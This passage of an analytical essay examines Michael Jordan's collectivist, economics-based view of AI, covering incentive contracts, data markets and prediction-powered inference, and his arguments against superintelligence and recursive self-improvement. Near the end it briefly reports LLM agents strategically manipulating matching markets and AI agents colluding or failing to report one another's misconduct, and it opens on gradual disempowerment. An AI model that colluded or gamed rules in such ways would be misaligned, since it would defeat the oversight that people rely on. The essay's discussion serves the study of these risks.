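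Their target is the programme of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, which they call "actually existing AI". It aims to match and surpass people, and it counts a machine as more intelligent the less it depends on human help. The link to power runs as follows:

1. If a laboratory wants credit for an autonomous machine, it has to show that the machine does the work without people.
2. The laboratory therefore puts as much money and computing power as it can into the machine and involves as few people as possible.
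3. So a small group comes to direct enormous resources, and its values spread wherever others use the machine.

As an example, Siddarth and colleagues cite the billion dollars that Microsoft invested in GPT-3, an early LLM, through OpenAI, which had a staff of about 150. That is nearly $7 million per employee, roughly the same as Soviet investment per planner at Gosplan, the state planning agency, in 1975. The comparison is weak evidence that the two had similar power, because Gosplan directed the investment of a whole country, while OpenAI was spending one company's money in competition with others.

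The paper's economic evidence is more substantial. It cites an estimate by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality since the mid-1970s. Siddarth and colleagues acknowledge, though, that this automation did not use the tools people now call AI. The estimate therefore shows that replacing workers can increase wage inequality, but it does not measure the effect of the newer systems.

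They also explain why human-level performance may be a particularly bad target. Suppose a worker does a job for $20 and a machine can do it for $19. An employer who switches saves $1, while the worker loses $20 of pay and may struggle to replace it. A machine that did the job for $2 would displace the same worker but free $18 for other uses, and a machine that did something no worker could do might displace nobody. This is a good argument against stopping at the human level. Developers who expect to pass that level quickly could answer that the worst stage will be short, although the displaced worker would still need another job.

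*How AI Fails Us* takes runaway machines more seriously than Jordan's essay did. It cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people or machines optimise for it. For example, a social network that maximises clicks may learn to spread outrage. The paper says the danger is greatest in systems that pursue ambitious goals on their own with few limits, and it recommends limited systems under close social constraint. It also criticises AI developers for building powerful independent machines that they themselves call the main source of long-term risk. People who fear extinction from AI could accept all of this, and some would conclude that nobody should build such machines.

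Siddarth and colleagues disagree with many of them about who should control AI. They argue that the hope of abundance and the fear of catastrophe both lead people to demand that a small, trusted group manage the technology. Their worry about concentrated control is reasonable, but it does not show that the fear of catastrophe is mistaken. If the machines were that dangerous, letting everyone build them would be no safer. A concentration of power that permanently ruined humanity's prospects would also be an existential catastrophe, though they do not make that claim.

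They want many projects that help people work and decide together, rather than one race towards general intelligence, and give Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy as examples. They also praise DeepMind's protein-folding program because it did something people were bad at and helped medical researchers with something people need. Their list of successes of this approach also includes search engines and social networks. These examples fit poorly with the main argument because Google and Facebook gained enormous power from products that connect people, partly because a social network becomes more useful to each member as others join.

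## The alternative he proposes: markets, contracts and error bars, 2019 to 2026

In his 2019 reply to commentators, Jordan wanted economics to join computing and statistics. His main example was charging drivers for a faster road. He and his colleagues have since worked out parts of the idea mathematically. They have designed contracts for people who know more than they reveal, modelled a market in personal data, and found a way to put error bars on conclusions drawn from a model's predictions. The 2025 paper *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* combines these pieces into a proposal for how engineers should design AI systems.

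### A culture and a market

The paper starts from Jordan's point that an LLM is as much like a culture as like a person. Where the writers of its training text agree, training turns their agreement into abstractions that any user can call up. Jordan notes that cultures also store stories, opinions and abstractions, and have personalities.

Under an unwritten bargain, website owners let search engines copy their pages and get visitors in return. A cook who publishes recipes gains readers this way, and perhaps some advertising income. An LLM gives the recipe itself, so readers don't need to visit the site and the cook gets nothing in return for the text. Jordan therefore wants AI systems to treat people as producers as well as consumers, as a market does. He thinks the systems now emerging are more like markets than like search engines, chatbots or personal secretaries, which he regards as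 roles within the market.

A few months earlier, a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist had published a similar view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares LLMs with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses information about what people want and what things cost into one number, losing most of the detail. An LLM makes a similarly incomplete but useful summary of human writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

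Farrell and colleagues also argue that making LLMs bigger will not turn them into intelligent agents, because the models have no conception of truth and falsity. They accept that some other artificial system could have such abilities, since human brains do. But where a model's training material came from is weak evidence of the limits of what it can do. Scientists also learned most of what they know from other people, and they still discover things. The collective view is more convincing as an argument about who deserves credit and payment.

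Jordan adds that behaviour that looks foolish in an individual can make sense for a group. In some experiments, a mouse finds twice as much food on the left branch of a maze as on the right. A lone mouse would do best to go left every time, but real mice go left only about two-thirds of the time. Suppose 30 mice enter a maze with 20 pieces of food on the left and 10 on the right. If they all go left, they share 20 pieces and leave 10 uneaten. If each goes left with probability two-thirds, about 20 go left and 10 go right, and each mouse gets roughly one piece. Jordan finds it plausible that the habit evolved for this reason, an explanation he takes from Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo.

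### Three styles of thinking and three kinds of uncertainty

Jordan wants engineers to combine three styles of thinking. The first, computational thinking, means dividing a problem into modules, hiding needless detail and making solutions work on a large scale. It led to the technology behind LLMs, but it developed around systems that had limited, carefully planned contact with the outside world.

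Inferential thinking means reasoning from known cases to unknown ones. A bank can calculate its customers' average balance from its own records alone, but a hospital that asks whether a treatment will help a new patient has to infer the answer from past patients, and it should say how uncertain that answer is.

Economic thinking concerns people who have their own goals and private knowledge, and who change their behaviour when the rules change. Its main tool here is mechanism design, the search for rules that would lead self-interested people to produce a desired outcome. This reverses game theory, which takes the rules as given and predicts what such people will do.

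Some disciplines already combine two of the three styles. Algorithmic game theory joins economics and computing, for example, and machine learning joins computing and statistics. Jordan argues that each makes too little use of the third. A machine-learning system that screens loan applications may be statistically sound until applicants learn which answers lead to approval.

The three styles also help with different kinds of uncertainty. The table applies them to a lender who wants to know whether an applicant will repay.

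| Source of uncertainty | Example | Would more records of the same kind help? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The lender has seen only 500 similar borrowers | Yes | Statistical error bars |
| Information asymmetry | The applicant knows she is about to lose her job | No | A contract that makes honesty worthwhile |
| Age and origin of the data | The records come from another country or from before a recession | No | Tracking where data came from |

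The fetal scan in the 2018 essay was an example of the last kind. Companies that respond to every doubt by collecting more data therefore address only one of the three sources.

### Contracts that remove the profit from bluffing

Jordan's work on contracts deals with information asymmetry. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, imagine a drug company that knows whether its drug works and a regulator that does not. A trial costs the company $10 million. The regulator approves every drug that passes a standard test, which 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones do. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect to lose money:

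0.05 × $100 million − $10 million = −$5 million

If approval is worth $1 billion, the same bluff is profitable:

0.05 × $1 billion − $10 million = $40 million

Companies would then have a reason to test drugs they knew to be useless. If there were 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless. The regulator could tighten its threshold so that only 0.5% of useless drugs passed, which would turn the $40 million profit into a $5 million loss. But the right threshold depends on how much approval is worth, and the company probably knows that better than the regulator.

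Bates and colleagues propose tying the reward to the strength of the evidence. The regulator grants a licence to earn up to the cost of the trial multiplied by an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most one when the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the drug is useless, so a useless drug earns a licence worth at most $10 million on average. That is what the trial cost, so the company can't expect to profit from testing a drug it knows is useless.

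The contract works like a bet against the claim that the drug is useless. The company stakes the cost of the trial and chooses its bet from a menu before it sees any results. The table shows two possible bets, assuming a standard one-sided test with the same power as the one above. The percentages are rounded.

| Result of the trial | Chance for a useless drug | Chance for an effective drug | Licence under bet A | Licence under bet B |
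|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 11% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Fairly strong | 9% | 32% | $50 million | Nothing |
| Very strong | 1% | 56% | $550 million | $1 billion |

A useless drug earns $10 million on average under either bet, so the company only recovers its stake. An effective drug earns about $325 million on average under bet A and $560 million under bet B. A company that knows its drug works, and could make $1 billion from it, will choose B. If the drug could make only $200 million, the company would prefer a bet that pays $200 million for any result in the top 5%. The regulator can offer both companies the same menu without knowing each drug's quality or market size.

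Bates and colleagues prove that a contract of this kind removes the expected profit from every useless drug if and only if each licence on the menu is the trial's cost multiplied by an e-value. They also prove that these contracts are the safest choice for a regulator who doesn't know how common useless drugs are. If companies could expect even a small profit from useless drugs, and such drugs were common enough, the harm from them would outweigh the benefit of the effective ones.

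They then estimated what a company could expect to gain by testing a placebo under three simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, assuming that the final trials cost $50 million in total.

| Standard of evidence | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
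| Success in one trial at a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | About zero | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The usual two-trial standard already deters bluffing except for the most profitable drugs, so the figures are more useful as a warning against relaxing it. The agency doesn't typically apply the loosest standard, but it did approve the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one trial with a significant result and one without. The estimates leave out other deterrents, such as lawsuits, sceptical insurers and damage to a company's reputation.

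A more serious limitation is that companies seldom know for certain that a drug is useless. Suppose a company thinks its drug has a 2% chance of working. Under bet B, a $10 million trial has an expected payoff of $21 million, so the company will go ahead. Nearly half of such drugs that earned a licence would be useless, compared with three-quarters under the original 5% test. Bates and colleagues say that a fuller model would have to show how much stricter the standard should be. The contract also requires a cap on what a company may earn from a drug, but the agency does not set one.

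Other researchers have taken up the idea. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), by Aaditya Ramdas and Ruodu Wang, includes the drug contract among its applications. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) traces the approach to Aleksey Tetenov, who in 2016 tied the testing threshold to the cost of the trial and the value of approval.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extended the contract to trials that run for months or years. A long trial gives a company another way to cheat, since it can stop when its results happen to look best. They prevent this by using a running score for the evidence. A useless drug has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching a score of 10 and a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however long the trial lasts. The regulator can therefore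 promise payments at milestones, as long as the payments, each divided by its milestone, add up to no more than the cost of the trial. For a $10 million trial, it could offer $50 million at a score of 10 and another $500 million at 100:

$50 million ÷ 10 + $500 million ÷ 100 = $10 million

Chugg and colleagues also cite a design by Velasevic and colleagues that uses related tests to protect customers of AI services from a provider that secretly switches them to a worse model. This application is closer than drug trials to Jordan's aim of contracts for markets in which AI systems take part.

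### A market for personal data

Jordan's work on personal data is less encouraging for people who trust markets. Suppose a payment app improves its service by learning about its users, and sells their data to advertisers because their fees do not cover its costs. The users lose privacy and get nothing extra in return, so they may leave.

The app can keep them by adding random noise to the data before selling it. More noise gives users more privacy but makes the data less accurate, so advertisers pay less. In the 2025 paper, Jordan considers leaving the amount of noise to the companies. He expects users to shop around for privacy, which would give each company a reason to offer some.

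Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *On Three-Layer Data Markets*, had already worked out how such a market would behave. Their model has a user, several platforms such as the payment app, and one data buyer. The platforms first decide whether to operate and how much noise to add. The user then chooses which platforms to join, the platforms set their prices, and the buyer decides whose data to buy. The user's gain is:

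gain = value of the services − privacy weight × information the buyer obtains

The privacy weight measures how much the user minds the buyer learning about her. If she minds enough, and the buyer values her data either highly or very little, the market settles where her net gain is zero. If she were gaining anything, a platform could add slightly less noise to her data, sell it at a higher price, and still keep her as a customer.

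More competition does not help the user. The table shows a small case of the model in which each service is worth 0.5 to her, her privacy weight is 3, and the buyer values the same information at 0.6. All the platforms hold data on exactly what the buyer wants to know.

| | One platform | Two platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the services to the user | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Her loss of privacy | 0.50 | 1.00 |
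| Her net gain | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the data to the buyer | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total price | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Buyer's net gain | 0 | 0.04 |

With two platforms, the user gets twice as much service and loses twice as much privacy. The buyer benefits because the two sets of data overlap, so each platform can charge only for what its data add to the other's. Fallah and colleagues find the same pattern as more platforms join, with the combined gain of everyone in the market rising but none of the increase going to the user.

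They then compare rules that a regulator might impose. If every platform can cover its costs without selling data, a complete ban on sales is best for the user. A ban works less well if some services depend on those sales. Suppose one of the two platforms is a small firm that would fall 0.02 short of covering its costs without them. With no rule, the user gains nothing. A ban drives the small firm out, which leaves her with one service and a gain of 0.50. If the rule requires both platforms to add a lot of noise (a variance of 18 in the model's units), both survive and she gains about 0.71. She does best, at 0.85, if the regulator bans the large platform from selling data and lets the small one sell only very noisy data.

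These rules work only if the buyer wants the data enough to pay for a noisy version. If not, the small firm leaves the market anyway and a ban is again the best policy. But where users care strongly about privacy, the model gives little reason to think that shopping around will protect them. They need a regulator who knows which firms depend on selling data, and firms have a reason to exaggerate how much they depend on it.

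The model also simplifies a great deal by letting one user stand for a whole group and assuming that every participant knows what the others want. Fallah and colleagues point out that data about one person can reveal facts about others, which their model leaves out. Pricing is another problem, because a seller can sell the same data repeatedly without using it up. According to Grainger College of Engineering's *When data doesn't play by the rules* (2026), researchers at the University of Illinois found that traditional pricing fails in data markets for this reason, and that letting the price vary with the quantity bought can make the market stable again.

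### Correcting predictions with a few true measurements

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) addresses a simpler problem, in which nobody is bluffing but the model may be wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, a paper that Jordan co-wrote, consider a scientist who has many cheap predictions and a few expensive measurements. Relying on the predictions risks a biased answer. Relying only on the measurements is safe but leaves a lot of uncertainty. PPI uses the measurements to find out how wrong the predictions are on average, then subtracts that error:

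corrected average = average of all the predictions − average of (prediction − truth) on the measured cases

Suppose a program uses satellite pictures to label 10,000 plots of land, and it labels 60% of them as having lost their forest. Inspectors visit another 100 plots, chosen at random, and find that 50 have lost their forest. The program wrongly reported a loss on ten of those 100 plots and was right about the rest. Its estimate is therefore too high by 10 percentage points on average, and the corrected estimate is 60% − 10% = 50%.

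The 95% error bars depend on how much the errors and the predictions vary:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ number of measurements + variance of the predictions ÷ number of predictions)

In the example, the variances are 0.09 and 0.24:

1.96 × √(0.09 ÷ 100 + 0.24 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.06

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 0.60 | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Inspections alone | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
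| PPI | 0.50 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

If the true share is 0.50, the predictions alone give the narrowest interval and the wrong answer. More pictures would narrow that interval further without correcting the mistake. They would also do little to reduce the PPI margin, which comes almost entirely from the 100 inspections. Halving that margin would take about four times as many inspections.

Jordan's favourite demonstration uses AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding program. Cells often alter a protein chemically after making it, and biologists wanted to know whether these changes are more common in disordered regions, the parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. An earlier study had used AlphaFold's predictions to identify these regions and treated the predictions as facts. Angelopoulos and colleagues took 10,803 data points from that study for which they had the true answers. In each of 100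 trials, they hid most of the answers at random, repeated the analysis with the rest, and compared the result with the truth.

The uncorrected predictions greatly overestimated the link and gave an interval that was far too narrow. PPI needed 316 true answers to show that the link existed, while the standard method needed 799. The size of this reduction varied between subjects.

| Subject | True measurements needed with PPI | Needed without predictions | Saving |
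|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins (AlphaFold) | 316 | 799 | 60% |
| Spiral galaxies | 189 | 449 | 58% |
| Deforestation in the Amazon | 21 | 35 | 40% |
| Health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 | 16% |
| Gene activity in yeast | 764 | 900 | 15% |

Jordan's later account of the AlphaFold result is less accurate. In the 2025 paper he writes that the proteins exhibit "quantum fluctuations", but the property in the original study was disorder. He also attributes the misleading intervals to AlphaFold, but they arose because researchers treated its predictions as measurements, a mistake possible with any model. The result shows that good average accuracy does not guarantee a sound scientific conclusion, but AlphaFold still reduced the number of true measurements needed by more than half.

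PPI makes no assumptions about how the model works, so it can correct a neural network that nobody understands. But in its basic form, the measured cases must represent the same population as the rest, and the model must be trained on separate data. If the inspectors had visited only plots near roads, their correction might be wrong for the interior of the forest. If the predictions are very poor, the original method can also give a wider interval than measurements alone would. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by using the data to set how much weight the predictions get.

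Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the formula for averages is closely related to older methods from survey sampling. They extended the approach to many other quantities and to today's opaque models. This supports Jordan's view that modern AI still has much to gain from older statistics.

PPI meets only part of his demand for error bars, because it describes a whole group of cases, such as the share of plots that have lost their forest, and not the chance that one particular prediction is right. For individual predictions, Jordan points to conformal inference, a different family of methods. Both approaches need some true answers to check against.

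In the 2025 paper Jordan also gives PPI an economic use. A company that sells predictions may slant them to suit its own interests. It has less reason to slant them if it knows that customers will check a sample against their own measurements. This should work when customers can measure the truth cheaply and switch to another supplier. It would do little to protect a customer who depends on a single supplier, or who cannot learn the truth until years later.

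### What people have put to use

Of the three pieces of research, PPI has gone furthest into practice, while the contracts and the data market remain mostly theory. Angelopoulos and colleagues released software with their paper so other scientists could apply the method to their own data. By early 2026 it had an introductory guide, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026). *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with a software package that helps researchers plan studies, for example by calculating how many true measurements they will need.

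Berkeley teaches part of Jordan's programme in a first-year course that he and his colleagues there designed in 2015. The course combines computing with statistics, and more than 1,500 students now take it each semester. Jordan would like to add economic topics such as auctions and contracts.

His main commercial example is United Masters, the music company on whose board he sits. A typical streaming service links musicians with listeners and keeps the income from subscriptions or advertising, so it has little reason to pass much of it on. United Masters adds brands as a third group. When a brand wants a song, a machine-learning model suggests one that suits its image and customers, and the artist gets paid at once. The company measures how audiences react, and other brands that want to reach the same people can approach the artist.

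Jordan reports that more than 1.5 million musicians have signed up and that brands such as the NBA and Bose use their music. He calls it a collectivist AI system that has created jobs. The example shows that such a market can operate on a large scale, but the number of sign-ups is weak evidence of how many musicians earn a living. Jordan gives no figures for their income, and as a board member he has an interest in the company's reputation. Brands also need a limited number of songs, so most of the money could still go to a small share of the artists. Jordan also acknowledges in a footnote that streaming platforms have a strong incentive to replace musicians with generative AI.

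### Who designs the market, and for whom

Jordan writes that many internet markets fail to reward creators, build trust or discourage harmful behaviour, and he partly blames a lack of mechanism design. He describes online advertising as an exception, a carefully designed market that has created revenue but has had mixed effects on social welfare. The exception weakens his diagnosis, because it suggests that the designer's goal matters as much as the designer's skill. A company that runs a market can use the same mathematics to serve its participants or to extract more money from them.

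Even in a well-run market, prices may not reflect harm to outsiders. Farrell and colleagues give the example of carbon emissions, which may go unpriced unless a government taxes them. They also note that central banks before 2008 watched a few key variables and largely overlooked the housing market, where the financial crisis was building. A collective can therefore fail as a whole, so comparing AI to a market does not show that AI will be safe.

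Markets also give more weight to people with more money, as the charge for the faster road did. One of Jordan's own measures of social welfare has the same bias, because it adds up the differences between what people are willing to pay and what they actually pay. A designer can correct for this, but choosing how is a political decision rather than a mathematical one.

Participants may also manipulate the rules, and some participants will now be machines. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested rules of the kind that assign workers to jobs, with LLMs as the participants. Economists have designed some of these rules so that nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. The theory's main predictions about stability and efficiency held up well, but only some LLMs were more truthful under a rule of this kind than under one that can reward lying. In the simulated labour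 market, some models did a good deal of strategic manipulation. Designers will therefore have to test their rules on the specific models that will use them.

Many of the theorems assume that participants act rationally and that the designer knows how they value things. The drug contract improves on this, because the regulator can offer the same menu without knowing a drug's quality or the size of its market. The data market depends much more on such knowledge. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) considers a designer who has to learn what motivates the other party, such as an insurer that offers discounts to a client. The insurer first experiments to find out which discounts change the client's behaviour, then uses them to steer it. Over time, the average loss from not having known the client's motives shrinks towards zero. But the proof requires the client to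 explore and learn in a reasonably sensible way, and a client who misled the insurer during the experiment could spoil the result.

Jordan acknowledges that this work is at an early stage. He compares AI with electrical engineering, whose founders could rely on Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. He writes that the builders of AI systems have no equivalent and that "we are winging it".

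## Superintelligence as science fiction: his arguments from 2023 to 2026

Before 2023, public warnings that AI might end humanity came mostly from philosophers, a few entrepreneurs and a minority of AI researchers. More prominent people joined them because of ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio signed it, and so did Stuart Russell, Jordan's colleague at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May to speak freely about the danger. At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, Russell and Hinton signed it, along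 with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

In 2014 Jordan said that, luckily, he never met people who believed in the singularity. By 2023 two of his former colleagues and a fellow Berkeley professor were telling governments to prepare for superhuman machines. He responded in interviews and talks over the next three years, usually with the phrase "science fiction". He applied it to the idea of smart machines killing all humans in July 2023, according to CGTN's summary of his *Expert* interview. He wanted researchers to work on accuracy, and on how AI systems handle uncertainty and "what if" questions.

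In February 2025 Jordan gave a keynote at a scientific conference in Paris, days before world leaders met there for a summit on AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had claimed that AGI was close, and Jordan called this "hype and hysteria", according to Dawn's *Scientists' conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025). He said that AGI "will happen someday, I don't say it won't", but that for now "humans are way smarter than machines".

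Jordan does not think AGI is impossible. When he calls superintelligence science fiction, he seems to mean partly that it is far away and partly that people picture it wrongly. The label itself is not evidence for either point, since novelists described submarines and moon rockets long before engineers built them. The British mathematician I. J. Good anticipated the complaint in a 1964 paper on "ultraintelligent" machines, which *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) discusses. Good found it curious that so few people outside science fiction raised the problem of controlling such a machine, and thought it "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". At the Nobel banquet sixty years later, Hinton warned of digital beings smarter than people, which he no longer regarded as science fiction (Hemmadi, 2024, *Smarter-than-human digital beings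 'no longer science fiction,' Hinton says in Nobel speech*).

### "A PR term"

Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk in May 2026 that AGI was "a PR term" that distorted research and confused young people. He had been blunter at the conference in Paris. *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, an account of it by the business school HEC Paris, reports that he "particularly hates" the term. He said Altman and Elon Musk wanted to take all of humanity's knowledge for free, spend trillions of dollars on a "super AGI", and save humanity with it, which he called "nonsense". He thought the conversation would be much more sober if people had kept calling the field machine learning.

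In *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI* (Thriving on Overload, 2025), Jordan told Ross Dawson that he is fairly comfortable defining learning as improving at certain tasks. He is much less happy trying to define intelligence, and doesn't know what it would mean to generalise it. A vague goal also suits a company that needs investors, because nobody can check how much progress it has made. Barfield (2025) reports in *Startups and academics clash* that many researchers suspected this and regarded the industry's claims about AGI as marketing.

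But people who worry about AI can do without the word. Good defined his machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is demanding but not empty. Yann LeCun, who is sceptical about LLMs, also rejects the term AGI, arguing that human intelligence is specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* reports that he and his co-authors propose that name instead. A regulator would have much the same questions about the machine under either name.

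Jordan's own attitude to such words supports this. He recalled visiting Amazon around 2000, when its machine-learning systems were predicting which ships would be late in the Indian Ocean. On whether the whole system understood transport, he said "Who cares?", since it made good predictions and let people plan around them. The same test applies to harm. A program that can break into a hospital's computers is a problem for the hospital whether or not it understands hospitals or anyone calls it intelligent.

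Jordan also can't hold both that the term is meaningless and that AGI will happen someday. On a charitable reading, he has a rough idea of what people mean by it, as most people do, but thinks it too loose to guide research. That is reasonable, but it isn't a reason to stop preparing for AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Barfield that AGI would deserve planning even if it were distant or uncertain. He admitted that the subject "sounds like science fiction", which makes it hard to raise.

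### Hinton's copies

Jordan's most specific target is Hinton. In October 2026 he gave Cerf his version of Hinton's reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers have figured out how the brain works.
2. They can reproduce it in silicon.
3. They can then copy it as many times as they want.
4. Combining what all the copies learn produces a kind of exponential growth.
5. The result is superintelligence.

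"None of the steps in this argument is credible," he said. He had been less sweeping fourteen months earlier, when he went through a shorter version in the conversation with Dawson, without naming Hinton, and said that "the scaling part, I guess, is okay". He objected then that nobody had figured out human intelligence.

Jordan has good grounds for that point, as neuroscientists are still working out how a single cell processes its inputs. But Hinton's own argument is different. In the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) compared two ways of building a computer that learns. One uses analogue hardware and lets the learning procedure exploit the quirks of that particular device. Hinton calls this computation mortal, because the knowledge works only on the device that learned it and disappears when the device breaks. A newer machine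 can acquire the knowledge only by imitating the older one's outputs, a process Hinton describes as slow and painful.

Digital computers have no such difficulty, because the same model behaves identically on any of them. Thousands of copies can therefore study different data and share what they learn by averaging. Suppose two copies of a network both start with a certain weight at 0.50. One copy's data suggest raising it to 0.54, and the other's suggest lowering it to 0.48. Both copies then adopt the average:

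(0.54 + 0.48) ÷ 2 = 0.51

They do this for every weight, so each copy now reflects both sets of data although it has seen only one. Two people can only share what they know by putting it into words, and much of it gets lost.

Jordan is wrong to call every step incredible, because copying a model and pooling what the copies learn are standard practice. Developers of large models routinely split the training data among many processors and combine the resulting corrections to the model. Jordan himself helped to develop ways of running one program on many machines.

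Jordan has better reason to doubt the next step, which he calls "exponential growth." More copies get through the data faster, but extra data tends to help less and less. For instance, when a program estimates an average from independent examples, a hundred times as many examples reduce the random error only to a tenth. The copies also share blind spots. If all the available records leave out a certain kind of patient, a thousand copies will learn no more about such patients than one copy would.

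Hinton's argument also doesn't depend on the claim about the brain. At a panel on intelligence research organised by CBMM, MIT's centre for the study of brains, minds and machines, he said that digital intelligence was probably "just a better form of intelligence", which could not have evolved because it uses so much energy. He thought that new developments in AI might not tell neuroscientists much. He told Yascha Mounk, a political scientist, that the brain had inspired neural networks, which is a claim about where the idea came from. In his Nobel lecture, quoted in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing "short-term profits"*, he joked that it had never occurred to him and his colleagues that they could win the physics prize for their work "if it wasn't how the brain works".

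Hinton worries largely because the machines differ from brains. Kalvapalle (2024), writing for the University of Toronto's news service, quotes him as saying that they are "so much better at sharing", and that this is what alarmed him. His argument is closer to this:

1. Digital networks can learn a great deal by adjusting their weights, whether or not brains learn that way.
2. Identical copies can pool what they learn far faster than people can.
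3. So digital networks may come to know and do more than people.

Hinton's argument is weakest on how far the kind of learning in its first step can go. Pooling makes a learner faster but doesn't widen the range of things it can learn, and a million copies of a chess program would still only play chess. The advantage in sharing is therefore very important if networks of this kind can acquire most human abilities, but much less so otherwise. Whether they can is a question about performance, so Jordan's remarks on the brain do little to answer it. Hinton's argument also doesn't show by itself that better machines would be dangerous. For that, he needs a further claim about their goals or about the people who control them.

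Jordan is also unimpressed by recursive self-improvement, the process behind the idea of a singularity. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that it feels like a metaphor. Researchers already work with recursive algorithms and improving algorithms, he said, and he didn't see this getting out of control like a virus. This is more an expectation than an argument against Good, who reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at intellectual activities, including designing machines, and so could design a better machine than they can.

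Whether that leads to an explosion depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose people need 12 months to design the first such machine, and each machine designs the next in half the time its own design took. The design times are then 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and the total never passes 24 months. If each design takes 90% as long as the last, the limit is 120 months. If the problems get harder exactly as fast as the designers improve, every generation takes a year and there is no explosion. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an explosion to begin in 2027, according to jefftk. To dispute that forecast, Jordan would have to show that the work gets harder quickly enough to prevent an explosion, which he hasn't tried to do.

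### Knowledge that stays local

His best argument against superintelligence comes from economics. He told Schrepel in November 2026 that he doubts a single model "sitting on a hill knowing everything" makes sense, because people keep much of what they know to themselves for privacy or competitive advantage. Other knowledge goes out of date almost as soon as anyone can record it. He gave Machine Learning Street Talk the example of walking past little markets in Copenhagen, where the goods, the prices and what he might like changed from moment to moment, so no amount of past data would reveal what a passer-by was about to buy.

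People also have reasons to mislead. A worker knows better than an employer how good she is, and may pretend to be better to get a higher wage, or worse so she can take it easy. Jordan told Dawson that Silicon Valley imagines a superintelligence that everyone will go to for answers, and that information asymmetry alone rules this out. He said there would be "lots of lying going on", by both people and computers.

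The economist Friedrich Hayek used similar reasoning in 1945 against central planning. Laid out in steps, Jordan's version is:

1. Many important decisions depend on knowledge that is local, brief or deliberately hidden.
2. No single system can gather all of it.
3. So no single system can make all these decisions well.

This argument is convincing against an all-knowing planner, and it should worry anybody who hopes to hand the economy to one machine. But superintelligence, as most people define it, only has to do better than humans, who have the same gaps in their knowledge. In 2019, for example, a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker without seeing their hidden cards. It handled the uncertainty better than they did, and varied its play so that they could not tell what cards it held.

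A company can also run copies of one powerful model in millions of phones, shops and offices, where each copy picks up local knowledge as it works. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy may keep the copies from pooling that knowledge. Jordan's point would then hold for the company as a whole, but each copy could still be very capable in its own setting.

Jordan makes a related point about human intelligence, which he says depends on asking others and on a culture that took centuries to build. He told Dawson that he wouldn't do very well on a desert island. He thinks people are too attached to the myth of Einstein pondering alone in a room. If he is right, the most powerful AI may well be a society of machines rather than a solitary genius, which would change the danger but not remove it.

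### When many machines interact

Two papers from early 2025 consider this possibility. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two driverless cars that are both trying to let an ambulance through may block it because they have learned opposite rules for doing so. Military systems that react to each other's preparations can escalate a dispute that neither side wanted. Collusion is a problem when people rely on the agents to compete or to check one another, as when two pricing programs learn to keep prices high, or when a program fails to report another's misconduct.

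Hammond and colleagues list information asymmetry among the conditions that make such failures more likely. Jordan uses the same concept to explain why a single superintelligence could not run everything. It also helps to explain why many competing agents might fail to reach a bargain that would benefit them all.

Markets have already had failures of this kind with much simpler programs. On 6 May 2010 US share prices fell about 9% and then recovered most of the loss within minutes, partly because automated traders were reacting to one another's sales. No single program had to be intelligent or badly built for this to happen. Regulators could study the crash and adjust the rules that halt trading, which supports Jordan's faith in better market design. They could do so because the damage was limited and reversible.

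Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe harm that might not be reversible. Their argument goes like this:

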